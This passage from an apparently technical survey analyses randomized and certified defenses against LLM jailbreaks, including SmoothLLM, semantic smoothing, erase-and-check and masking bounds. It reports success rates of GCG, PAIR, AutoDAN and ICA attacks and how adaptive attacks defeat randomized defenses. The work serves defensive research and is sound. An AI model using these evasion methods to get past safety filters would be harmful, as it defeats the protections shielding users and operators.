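The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many edits hit the suffix. Take a prompt of $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and let $M$ be the number of positions that the defense edits in each copy. There are $\binom{m}{M}$ ways to choose these positions. For exactly $i$ of them to fall in the suffix, the draw must include $i$ of its $m_S$ positions and $M-i$ of the other $m-m_S$, so

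$$P(i) = \frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of drawing a certain number of aces in a hand of cards. A small correction is necessary because a random replacement can happen to equal the original character, with probability $u = 1/v$ for an alphabet of $v$ characters. The probability that at least $k$ characters really change is then

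$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} P(i) \sum_{r=k}^{i} \frac{i!}{r!\,(i-r)!}\;(1-u)^{r}\,u^{i-r}.$$

The SmoothLLM paper prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs, both in the formula and in its proof. For example, editing one position of a four-character prompt with two characters in the suffix hits the suffix half the time, but the printed formula gives one quarter.

The prompts that Robey and colleagues used for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At $q = 5\%$ the defense edits eight characters per copy. With their alphabet of 100 characters, the corrected formula gives the following results for ten copies.

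| Changed characters needed to break the suffix ($k$) | One copy is safe ($\alpha$) | The vote is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

Editing 16 characters instead of 8 raises $\alpha$ for $k = 5$ to about 0.99. The defense therefore works against a suffix that takes somewhat more edits to break, but the extra edits also do more damage to the prompt.

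This formula is not a certificate in Cohen and colleagues' sense. Their theorem uses $p_A$, which the defender measures on the image at hand, and covers every change up to a certain size. The SmoothLLM formula instead depends on $k$, a property of the attack that the defender cannot determine from a prompt. The attacker can try to increase $k$ by searching for a suffix that tolerates edits, and a jailbreak in ordinary prose may have no such threshold. The formula therefore proves that voting defeats attacks that are assumed to be fragile. Other methods prove guarantees for text without assuming anything about how the attack works, but only up to a limited attack size.

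### The 2025 revision

Even GCG suffixes do not behave exactly as the formula assumes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how success on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B changes with the number of edited characters. It declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some $k$. For GCG on Llama-2 with swaps, the success rate after $i$ edits was roughly

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013.$$

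The constant at the end means that about 1% of attacks survive however many characters the defense edits.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable. Once at least $k$ characters have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives a lower bound for a single copy,

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} P(i),$$

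with the hypergeometric term now printed correctly. The bound leaves out the small chance that a replacement equals the original character, so it is very slightly too high.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organization that runs Llama-2 and wants at least a 95% chance of withstanding a GCG attack, so it accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The fitted curve reaches 5% at about 5.5 edits, so $k$ is 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100, and with 10% of characters swapped, they suggest ten copies, but their formula requires fewer. It gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.93, so two copies would be enough if ties count as defended.

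The revised guarantee still depends on how the attack behaves. The defender has to estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, separately for each model, attack and type of edit, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defense. They also found that under random edits, the success rate of PAIR, which uses natural-language prompts, fell more slowly than that of GCG and leveled off at a higher value. An estimate of $\varepsilon$ based on GCG therefore no longer holds if the attacker switches to PAIR.

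### Attacks in fluent language

Robey and colleagues tested PAIR on JailbreakBench, with ten copies and 5% of characters edited.

| PAIR's success rate | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM helped more than the perplexity filter against the fluent attack, particularly on Vicuna and GPT-4, but nearly half the attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. Both defenses reduced GCG's average success rate to below 1%, and the filter needs much less computation.

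Later comparisons found similar or worse results for SmoothLLM. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that PAIR succeeded 46% of the time against Vicuna-13B protected by SmoothLLM with swaps, and the genetic algorithm AutoDAN succeeded 56% of the time. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) measured a 66% success rate for PAIR. Both groups were proposing rival defenses, but their figures are close enough to those of Robey and colleagues to be credible.

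Both a harmful request and the fictional story that persuades the model to comply remain readable when a few characters are wrong. Stronger edits do not solve this problem, because they make both unreadable. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) counted how often a Vicuna model protected by SmoothLLM recognized and refused a harmful request. Against PAIR, the refusal rate rose from 62% with 5% of characters changed to 72% with 15%, then fell to 54% with 30%. Against GCG, it fell from 86% with 10% of characters changed to 24% with 30%. When many characters were changed, the model often replied that it did not understand the instruction. That reply is harmless, but a user with a legitimate question would get it too.

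### Quality and queries

Even light edits make answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, Robey and colleagues found that Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% patches and 20 copies, and to 62.1% with 5% swaps and ten copies. Guessing would score 50%, so the swaps removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Patches preserve more quality, but swaps protect better against GCG, so the best safety and quality figures come from different settings.

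The loss is larger when the model has to write a full answer. Hase and colleagues found that SmoothLLM's default of ten copies and 10% swaps lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 61.5 to 27.8. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions such as a word count, fell from 47% to 24%. The model follows exact instructions less well because a wrong character may change what the user asked for.

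To limit the damage, Robey and colleagues suggest using the edited copies only for the vote and answering the original prompt. They report that this restored instruction following without weakening the defense. However, under their rule as printed, the model answers the original prompt when the vote on the copies is "safe". That would undo the defense, since a suffix that fails on the copies can still work on the original. They presumably mean that the model should answer the original only if it complies with most of the copies, and otherwise refuse, which is the rule later work adopted.

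SmoothLLM also needs $N$ answers for every prompt. Robey and colleagues consider this efficient because GCG uses 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. They put the ratio of GCG's queries to SmoothLLM's at five to six orders of magnitude, but with ten copies it is about 26,000, or a little over four orders of magnitude. More importantly, the comparison favors the defense because an attacker can reuse a suffix after producing it once, while the defender has to process the additional copies for all traffic, nearly all of it harmless. With ten copies, a service that receives a million prompts a day would have to generate nine million additional answers.

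Adding copies increases the delay for users less than it increases the computation, because the copies can run in parallel. On one GPU, the time per prompt for Vicuna rose only from about 3.7 seconds with two copies to 4.2 with ten.

### Rewording instead of random characters

Semantic smoothing keeps the vote but replaces the random character edits with changes that preserve meaning. Ji and colleagues have a language model correct the spelling, change the verb tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarize it, paraphrase it or convert it to a formatted document. They train a small network to choose the change for each prompt, rewarding refusals of jailbreaks and correct answers to harmless prompts. It learned to favor summaries and reformatting for suspicious prompts, and minor corrections for ordinary ones.

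With this network, PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests to Vicuna and AutoDAN on 26%, compared with 46% and 56% under SmoothLLM with swaps. The model scored 84.4 on AlpacaEval with the network, 86.9 with no defense, and 58.7 with SmoothLLM. Some of the network's training examples came from GCG and PAIR, which may have helped it against them, but none came from AutoDAN. When Ji and colleagues ran the attacks directly against the defended model, PAIR's success rate rose to 34% and AutoDAN's to 42%.

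Voting seems to have contributed little against fluent attacks. PAIR succeeded 36% of the time and AutoDAN 50% after a single paraphrase of the prompt, compared with 40% and 52% after a vote over several paraphrases. The binomial formula would predict this if many of these jailbreaks survive most paraphrases, since a majority vote only reinforces the most common result among the copies. The type of change mattered more. Using only summaries reduced both attacks to 28%, probably because a summary drops much of the fictional setting, but it also lowered the AlpacaEval score to 63.1.

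Ji and colleagues also found that when Vicuna paraphrased a prompt with a gibberish GCG suffix, it often turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as a request to answer in a certain format or tone. Human evaluators saw a model's answer and two such paraphrases, made from different suffixes for the same request, and picked the paraphrase that matched the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So at least some suffixes have a meaning for the model, and paraphrasing can preserve it. With voting over paraphrases, GCG still succeeded 12% of the time on Vicuna.

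The same group's self-denoising method hides random words in each copy of the prompt, has the language model fill the gaps, and takes a vote across the completed copies. With 30% of words hidden, the model refused 86% of existing PAIR prompts, compared with at most 72% under SmoothLLM. The refusal rate with self-denoising fell to 68% when the attack targeted the defended model directly.

### Noise in the embeddings

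Hase and colleagues returned to Gaussian noise by adding it to the embeddings of the user's text. This avoids misspellings, although only someone who runs the model can do it. One version lengthens or shortens each embedding $e$ without changing its direction, which may carry much of the meaning:

$$\tilde{e} = e + z\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_2}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The method also votes differently, one token at a time. The model predicts the next token of the answer for each of ten noisy copies of the prompt, and the most common prediction becomes the next token for all of them. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the original prompt and those tokens. Like GCG, this works because a model usually continues the way it began, so one that has begun to refuse usually goes on refusing. The method needs no judge, and only the first 20 tokens require extra computation.

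On Vicuna, noise with $\sigma = 0.8$ reduced GCG's success from 94% to 9% and the AlpacaEval score from 61.5 to 57.7. PAIR's success fell less, from 84% to 50% with almost no loss of quality, and to 30% with stronger noise that lowered the score to 50.3. Hase and colleagues used existing attack prompts from JailbreakBench, a static test set, and chose different kinds and amounts of noise for different attacks. A deployed system would have to choose its noise without knowing which attack was coming.

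### Disrupting and then repairing the prompt

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines SmoothLLM with semantic smoothing. The system randomly edits characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of the seven rewordings. The model answers each copy, and a majority vote decides the result. The random edits break up the attack, and the rewording restores normal text that the model can handle. The idea comes from denoised smoothing for images, which cleans each noisy copy before classifying it.

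The table gives their results on Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies. In the adaptive PAIR column, the attack ran directly against the defended model. The last column gives accuracy on an instruction-following test.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive PAIR | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
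| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Semantic smoothing alone gives most of the improvement over SmoothLLM, and the random edits add a few percentage points. The combination takes about 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 0.7 seconds with one.

The guarantee in the title is a condition on the single copies. For the vote to be safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, it is enough that

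$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

With ten copies, the bound requires an $\alpha$ of at least 0.89 to guarantee a 95% chance of a safe vote. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but under the exact binomial formula an $\alpha$ of about 0.70 is enough. Like the original SmoothLLM formula, the condition does not show that any particular attack leaves $\alpha$ high enough, and PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo evidently often left it too low.

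Lin and colleagues adapted only one attack, PAIR, to their defense. They argue that GCG cannot target it directly because the defense is not differentiable, an argument that had already failed for image defenses in 2018.

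## Certified guarantees against token changes

SmoothLLM's formula only covers attacks assumed to be fragile. Other researchers have proved guarantees for text that hold against every attack that adds or changes at most a certain number of tokens. These guarantees usually apply to a harmfulness detector in front of the chat model, not to the chat model's own answers. Under a typical guarantee, a detector that flags a harmful request will still flag it after an attacker changes any $d$ of its tokens.

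Detectors are easier to certify than image classifiers because they need a guarantee against only one kind of error, which is missing a harmful prompt that an attacker has made to look harmless. Nobody gains from causing the opposite error. A certified detector can therefore flag a prompt on very slight evidence, as long as it does not flag too many harmless prompts.

### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

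*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It uses a filter, which is any model that labels text as harmful or safe. Against suffix attacks, the procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

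The proof takes one step. Suppose an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. Erasing exactly $|\alpha|$ tokens removes the suffix and nothing else, so one of the versions is $P$ itself. If the filter flags $P$, the procedure rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix contains. On average over any set of harmful requests,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\text{filter}(P)\right] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d,$$

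where each function is 1 if it flags the text and 0 otherwise.

Measuring the guarantee therefore requires only plain harmful requests, not attacks. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of the AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. Its training and test requests came from the same collection, so it may do worse on other kinds of request. The guarantee also does not cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form, and an attacker who rewords a request until the filter misses it does not need a suffix.

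The guarantee depends on rejecting a prompt after a single flag. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same shortened versions. If the filter flags $s$ of the versions of the plain request, the longest suffix that the vote could possibly certify is

$$\min\left(s-1,\ \lfloor d/2 \rfloor\right)$$

tokens. Each suffix token adds a version on which the filter may fail, and a request soon stops looking harmful as it loses words, so $s$ is often small.

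The detection guarantee does not weaken as $d$, the maximum number of added tokens, grows, but computation and false alarms increase. Checking for a suffix of up to $d$ tokens requires $d+1$ runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the number of versions to check grows roughly as $nd$. The defender has to try deletions because the attacker inserts tokens, and a certificate for an altered input must search in the reverse direction of the attacker's changes, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

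Scattered insertions require the most computation because the procedure has to erase every possible set of up to $d$ tokens. When $d$ is six, this produces about 6,500 versions of a 14-token prompt and 1.3 billion versions of a 100-token prompt. On short test prompts, the average time with DistilBERT rose from 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, a harmless prompt would fail about 2% of the time with 21 versions and 63% of the time with 1,000. Real errors are not independent, because neighboring versions are similar. But some harmless prompts can also fail because they contain harmful ones. For example, removing the last word of "how to build a bomb shelter" leaves "how to build a bomb."

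In the suffix tests, over 97% of harmless prompts passed with the Llama 2 filter and over 98% with DistilBERT. A false-alarm rate of 2% would still be 40 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused. The test was also easy, because ChatGPT had written the harmless prompts on subjects such as Marie Curie and solar energy, and they averaged about 14 tokens. Erase lengths of 20 or 30 exceed that average, so the results at those lengths are little evidence about longer prompts. Lin and colleagues list erase-and-check among the defenses that tend to refuse harmless requests.

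Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only some of the shortened versions, which is faster but gives up the guarantee. They used GCG to optimize suffixes against the DistilBERT filter, and 12 tokens were enough to cut its detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30% of the versions raised the rate above 90%. Such a sample includes the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have recognized requests that had lost a few words or kept part of the suffix. The suffixes targeted only the filter, so an attack on the whole procedure might do better.

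### The knapsack bound

Chen and colleagues derived guarantees for randomized detectors in the same paper as their attack on perplexity filters, which defeated them. Such a detector makes many copies of a prompt $x$, alters tokens at random in each copy, and scores each copy from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). It flags the prompt if the average score, $p_A$, reaches a threshold $\tau$. A guarantee must show how far an attacker can lower this average by changing $d$ tokens.

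The defender knows the detector's average score over copies of the original prompt, but not which copies scored high. The proof therefore assumes the worst case, in which all the high scores went to copies that the original prompt produces often and the attacked prompt produces rarely.

Finding this worst case is a knapsack problem. Each possible altered copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked prompt. The chosen items must have a total weight of $p_A$ and the smallest possible total value. Since items can be split, the solution is to take those with the lowest value per unit of weight first. For Gaussian noise on images, this method gives Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

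Random masking is the simplest case for text. The defense replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $\beta$, independently of the others. Suppose the original and attacked prompts differ at $d$ positions. The possible copies of the original then fall into two groups:

- With probability $\beta^d$, all $d$ positions are masked. The attacked prompt produces exactly the same copies with the same probability, so their value per unit of weight is 1.
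- With probability $1-\beta^d$, at least one of the $d$ positions still shows its original token. The attacked prompt has a different token there and can never produce such a copy, so the value is 0.

The worst-case detector gives its high scores to the second group first. This group can account for at most $1-\beta^d$ of the average score. Whatever remains must come from copies that both prompts share, which gives

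$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1-\beta^d),$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the average score of the attacked prompt. If the right side is negative, the bound guarantees nothing. The detector is certain to flag the attacked prompt if the right side is at least $\tau$, so the certified radius is the largest whole number $d$ with

$$d \le \frac{\log(1-p_A+\tau)}{\log \beta}.$$

Take $\beta = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.995$ and $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, the threshold that Chen and colleagues used.

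| Changed tokens ($d$) | Share of copies in common ($\beta^d$) | Guaranteed average score | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | yes |
| 3 | 0.001 | none | no |

Certifying three tokens would require $p_A$ to be at least 0.99905. Even a perfect detector could not certify five tokens, because $\beta^5$ is smaller than the threshold.

The overlap shrinks much faster than with images. Gaussian noise gives useful radii at $p_A = 0.6$ with a threshold of one half, whereas masking with $\beta = 0.1$ certifies nothing at $p_A = 0.9$. This is why Chen and colleagues certify a detector instead of the chat model. Even at $p_A = 1$, the bound for two changed tokens is only 0.01. For a chat model, that would guarantee a safe answer at least 1% of the time, which is useless. The same bound can be useful for a detector because its threshold can be set below 1%.

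No proof can raise the bound if the defender knows only $p_A$, because a detector with that $p_A$ could behave exactly as badly as the bound allows. A stronger guarantee would need more information about the detector, such as its scores on other prompts.

### Measured radii

Chen and colleagues tested four language models as detectors on 50 AdvBench requests, with $\beta = 0.1$. For each request, they computed a 99% confidence lower bound on $p_A$ from a million altered copies. Besides masking, they certified random replacement, which swaps a token for another from the vocabulary, and a version of SmoothLLM that replaces characters. A diffusion model repaired the altered text before it went to the detector. The last column of the table gives estimates of how many changes a request can undergo and still be harmful.

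| Average certified radius | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Semantic limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random replacement (tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| SmoothLLM (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

In theory, random replacement is at least as good as masking at the same $p_A$ and $\beta$, except when $\beta$ is extremely high. With random replacement, every randomized copy of the original prompt can also arise from the attacked prompt, although some are very unlikely to. The advantage shrinks toward zero as the vocabulary grows and is tiny at about 50,000 tokens.

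The radii depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, the detector flags a prompt if about one altered copy in 22,000 looks harmful, which is close to erase-and-check's rule of rejecting after a single flag. The next table gives averages over three of the detectors.

| Threshold | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
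| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for masking follows from the formula. With one changed token and $\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed score is at most 0.1, and it reaches 0.1 only if $p_A$ is exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish.

Chen and colleagues chose the detector's threshold using 100,000 altered copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the true rate at which it flags altered copies of that prompt is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence. They state that this bound, which comes from the same prompts used to choose the threshold, does not establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general.

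Running such a detector would take a lot of computation. If an attacked prompt scores at the threshold, the system needs about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of including at least one that looks harmful. Computing the published certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

Certificates of this kind typically take about 2,000 runs of the model per input. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that takes one run, plus any needed to choose the label. But it only guarantees that the share of inputs it wrongly approves stays below a chosen level on average, and it assumes that the unaltered inputs resemble those used for calibration. An average guarantee is weaker protection for a chat system than for ordinary image traffic, because an attacker can choose which harmful request to send.

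A second setting, meant to represent suffix attacks, gives larger radii. The defense keeps the first ten tokens of the request fixed, appends 20 copies of a padding string, and randomly alters the padding and the rest of the request. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and $\beta = 0.25$, the average certified radius was 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 6.57 for masking. These figures count replaced tokens within the altered region, not the length of a suffix that an attacker could append.

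The certified radii mostly reflect the noise setting. AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, so the first ten tokens, which the defense always keeps, usually contain much of the harmful request, and the detector can recognize it whatever happens to the rest. Under the masking formula, even a perfect detector could certify at most 4 tokens at $\beta = 0.1$, 7 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 14 at $\beta = 0.5$. The measured averages were 3.87, 6.57 and 12.35. At $\beta = 1$ the defense erases everything after the tenth token, so the certified radius is infinite.

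### Token distance and meaning

An infinite radius is undesirable because added words can change what a prompt asks for. For example, a harmful question followed by an instruction not to answer it may reasonably count as harmless, but a detector that ignores everything after the tenth token would still flag the prompt.

Chen and colleagues define $K(x)$ as the smallest number of tokens whose removal leaves a request without its harmful meaning. If a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, then $K(x) = 2$. Changing both words can make the request harmless, so a correct detector should not be robust to every change of two tokens. Its radius can be at most

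$$K(x) - 1.$$

Chen and colleagues estimated $K(x)$ themselves for the 50 requests, with one annotation per request, and the limit averaged 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's 2.02 is close to the most that a correct detector could achieve on these requests, but it covers almost none of the attacks in use, because a GCG suffix has 20 tokens and a handwritten jailbreak can have hundreds. The proof also covers only token replacements, not insertions or deletions.

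The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Changing two tokens can make a harmful request harmless, while a paraphrase can change nearly every token and keep the request intact. The usual limit on pixel changes in image classification works better because changes within it do not alter what the picture shows.

A second limit arises because the random changes sometimes hide all the important words. This happens with probability $\beta^{K(x)}$, so the average score cannot exceed $1-\beta^{K(x)}$ if the detector recognizes only the important words that remain. Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times within one prompt to see how the limits change with length.

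| Repetitions | Semantic limit | Limit from random changes ($\beta = 0.25$) | Certified, $\beta = 0.25$ | Certified, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 | 3.82 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 | 3.94 |

As repetition lengthens the prompt, the certified radii for random replacement with Llama-3-8B fall further behind the semantic limit. Repetition is artificial, but the shrinking overlap would also limit the radii for natural long prompts. Altering unimportant words more often than important ones might help, but nobody has yet found a practical way to prove tight bounds for this approach.

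Some methods certify robustness to changes that preserve meaning, rather than to a limited number of arbitrary changes. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, targets changes such as replacing words with synonyms. Requiring changes to preserve meaning is closer to the assumption behind the image bound, but a jailbreak usually does more than swap synonyms.

### Text diffusion models as purifiers

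A language model often misreads text full of masks or random words, which lowers $p_A$ and with it the radius. Chen and colleagues therefore repair each altered copy before passing it to the detector. This is the text version of DiffPure, with a diffusion model trained to undo random token masking or replacement instead of Gaussian noise. They treat the purifier and the detector as a single scoring function in the proof, so the bound applies unchanged.

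The purifier may fail to reproduce a gibberish suffix because such strings are improbable, while ordinary sentences are easier to restore. It can also change a request's meaning, as in one example where it turned a request to "hack into" a corporate network into a request to "log into" it. If this happened often, the detector would miss the harmful request and $p_A$ would fall.

Chen and colleagues also used ordinary language models as purifiers for the Llama-3-8B detector. Vicuna and Llama-3 followed the repair instructions so poorly that the certified radius was zero. With masking, GPT-4o certified 2.76 tokens on average, compared with 1.82 for the diffusion model. With random replacement in the suffix setting, it certified only 1.28, compared with 6.41 for the diffusion model. Random replacements, unlike masks, do not show the purifier which words to repair, and GPT-4o changed too many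 words, often turning harmful ones into harmless ones.

The radius of 2.76 is higher than the semantic limit of 2.12. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request from context after the words that made it harmful were gone, and the detector then flagged the reconstruction. The radius is therefore larger partly because the detector tends to flag prompts that are no longer harmful.

### An error in a published proof

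Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. Their system makes many copies of a prompt, each with the chat template intact and a random part of the user's tokens hidden. It classifies each copy as safe or harmful and takes a majority vote. They also train the model on partly hidden prompts so that it can recognize a request from the remaining tokens. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

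Let $N$ be the number of user tokens, $k$ the number that remain visible and $r$ the number that the attacker changes. A copy hides all the changed tokens with probability

$$\rho = \frac{\binom{N-r}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

Only these copies are certain to be the same for the original and the attacked prompt. In the worst case, the attacker takes a share of $1-\rho$ away from the winning class and gives it to the other class. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two classes before the attack, the vote is safe if

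$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho).$$

The proof by Cheng and colleagues ends with this condition, but their theorem states it as $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$. The right side is too small by 1, and the paper's algorithm uses the same wrong condition.

The error invalidates the main result. With 70% of the tokens visible and one changed token, $\rho$ is 0.3. The proof then requires a margin above 1.4, but the margin between two shares cannot exceed 1. The table's second column shows the most that the correct condition allows, even with a perfect classifier.

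| Visible tokens | Changed tokens the proof can certify | Reported average radius (GCG) | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 14.6 | 8 |
| 50% | 0 | 18.4 | 15 |
| 30% | 1 | 22.5 | 21 |
| 10% | 6 | – | 28 |

The reported average does not follow from the theorem's wrong condition either. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies and a 99.9% confidence level, so even a unanimous vote puts the lower limit on $p_A$ at about 0.99993. With 70% of the tokens visible, that condition would certify at most seven changed tokens.

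The corrected bound is essentially Chen and colleagues' masking bound with a threshold of one half, because a majority vote needs more than half of the copies. This is why the bound certifies so little. The proof also compares prompts position by position, so it covers only replacements, although the paper's attacker can also make insertions and deletions.

Other figures in the paper are unreliable too. The text gives SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 4.2% and a radius of 2.10 tokens, but in the paper's table, 4.2 is the radius, 2.10 is the response time in seconds, and the certified accuracy is 62.1%. The paper also reports that the defense cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result does not depend on the proof, but it is evidence only about the attacks tested.

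### White-box attacks on randomized defenses

A certificate gives a lower limit on robustness, and an attack gives an upper limit, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. Chen and colleagues ran their white-box attack, I²-GCG, against three randomized defenses on the same 50 requests, using 20-token suffixes. The table shows the share of requests that the defended system refused. The same attack had reduced the refusal rate of deterministic defenses, such as perplexity filters, to almost zero.

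| Model | Random replacement | Masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 80% | 64% |

Chen and colleagues call these figures loose upper bounds. The random changes make each trial's result so noisy that the search did not converge reliably even in 1,000 steps, and it therefore probably missed many suffixes that work. Masking scored higher than SmoothLLM, but they think this is probably because its greater randomness makes it harder to attack, not because it is safer. Random image defenses had looked strong for the same reason until attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

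They also argue that 20 tokens can reverse a detector's decision, for example by asking the model not to answer the question. This shows that the detector's label is fragile, but such a suffix does not give the attacker a harmful answer. The failed search is better evidence that the figures in the table are too high.

ICA, a much simpler attack that fills the prompt with made-up examples of compliance, supports that conclusion for attackers who are not limited to a short suffix. It needs no knowledge of the defense. Vicuna refused 66% of the ICA prompts without a defense, but only 30% with masking and 16% with random replacement, so both defenses made the attack more successful.

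## Adversarial training on text prompts

Adversarial training changes the model by training it on attacks, whereas filters, paraphrasers and smoothing are mostly added to a finished model. On images, it was one of the few defenses whose results largely held up under stronger tests. On text, the first attempt failed. A later one that ran GCG during training stopped most GCG attacks but far fewer attacks written in ordinary language.

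### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss of each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

As before, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, so $x'$ can be any image within the limit. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labeled images. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the expression were close to zero, almost no permitted change could fool the network. In practice, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness but not proof.

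In one training step on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8, a pixel value of 120 can move anywhere between 112 and 128. The program first moves it to a random point in that range, say 123. It then takes seven PGD steps, none of which may take the value outside the range. The first might raise it by 2, to 125. The program then trains on the attacked image with its original label, adjusting $\theta$ to lower the loss. The next time the same image comes up, the network has changed, and the program computes a new attack from a new random start.

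Changing $\theta$ also changes which attack is worst, so it is not obvious that the last adjustment helps. By Danskin's theorem, a small step down the gradient computed at the worst attack also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because the network is not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

The resulting network labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under the hardest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about eight percentage points. Robustness also required a large network. Small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

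### Why the attacks must be recomputed

An attack works best against the network it was computed on. When Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step attacks on an ordinarily trained copy of their network, the defended network labeled 86.0% of the images correctly, almost as many as without an attack. Attacks computed on a second defended copy reduced this to 64.2%, and attacks computed on the network itself reduced it to 50.0%.

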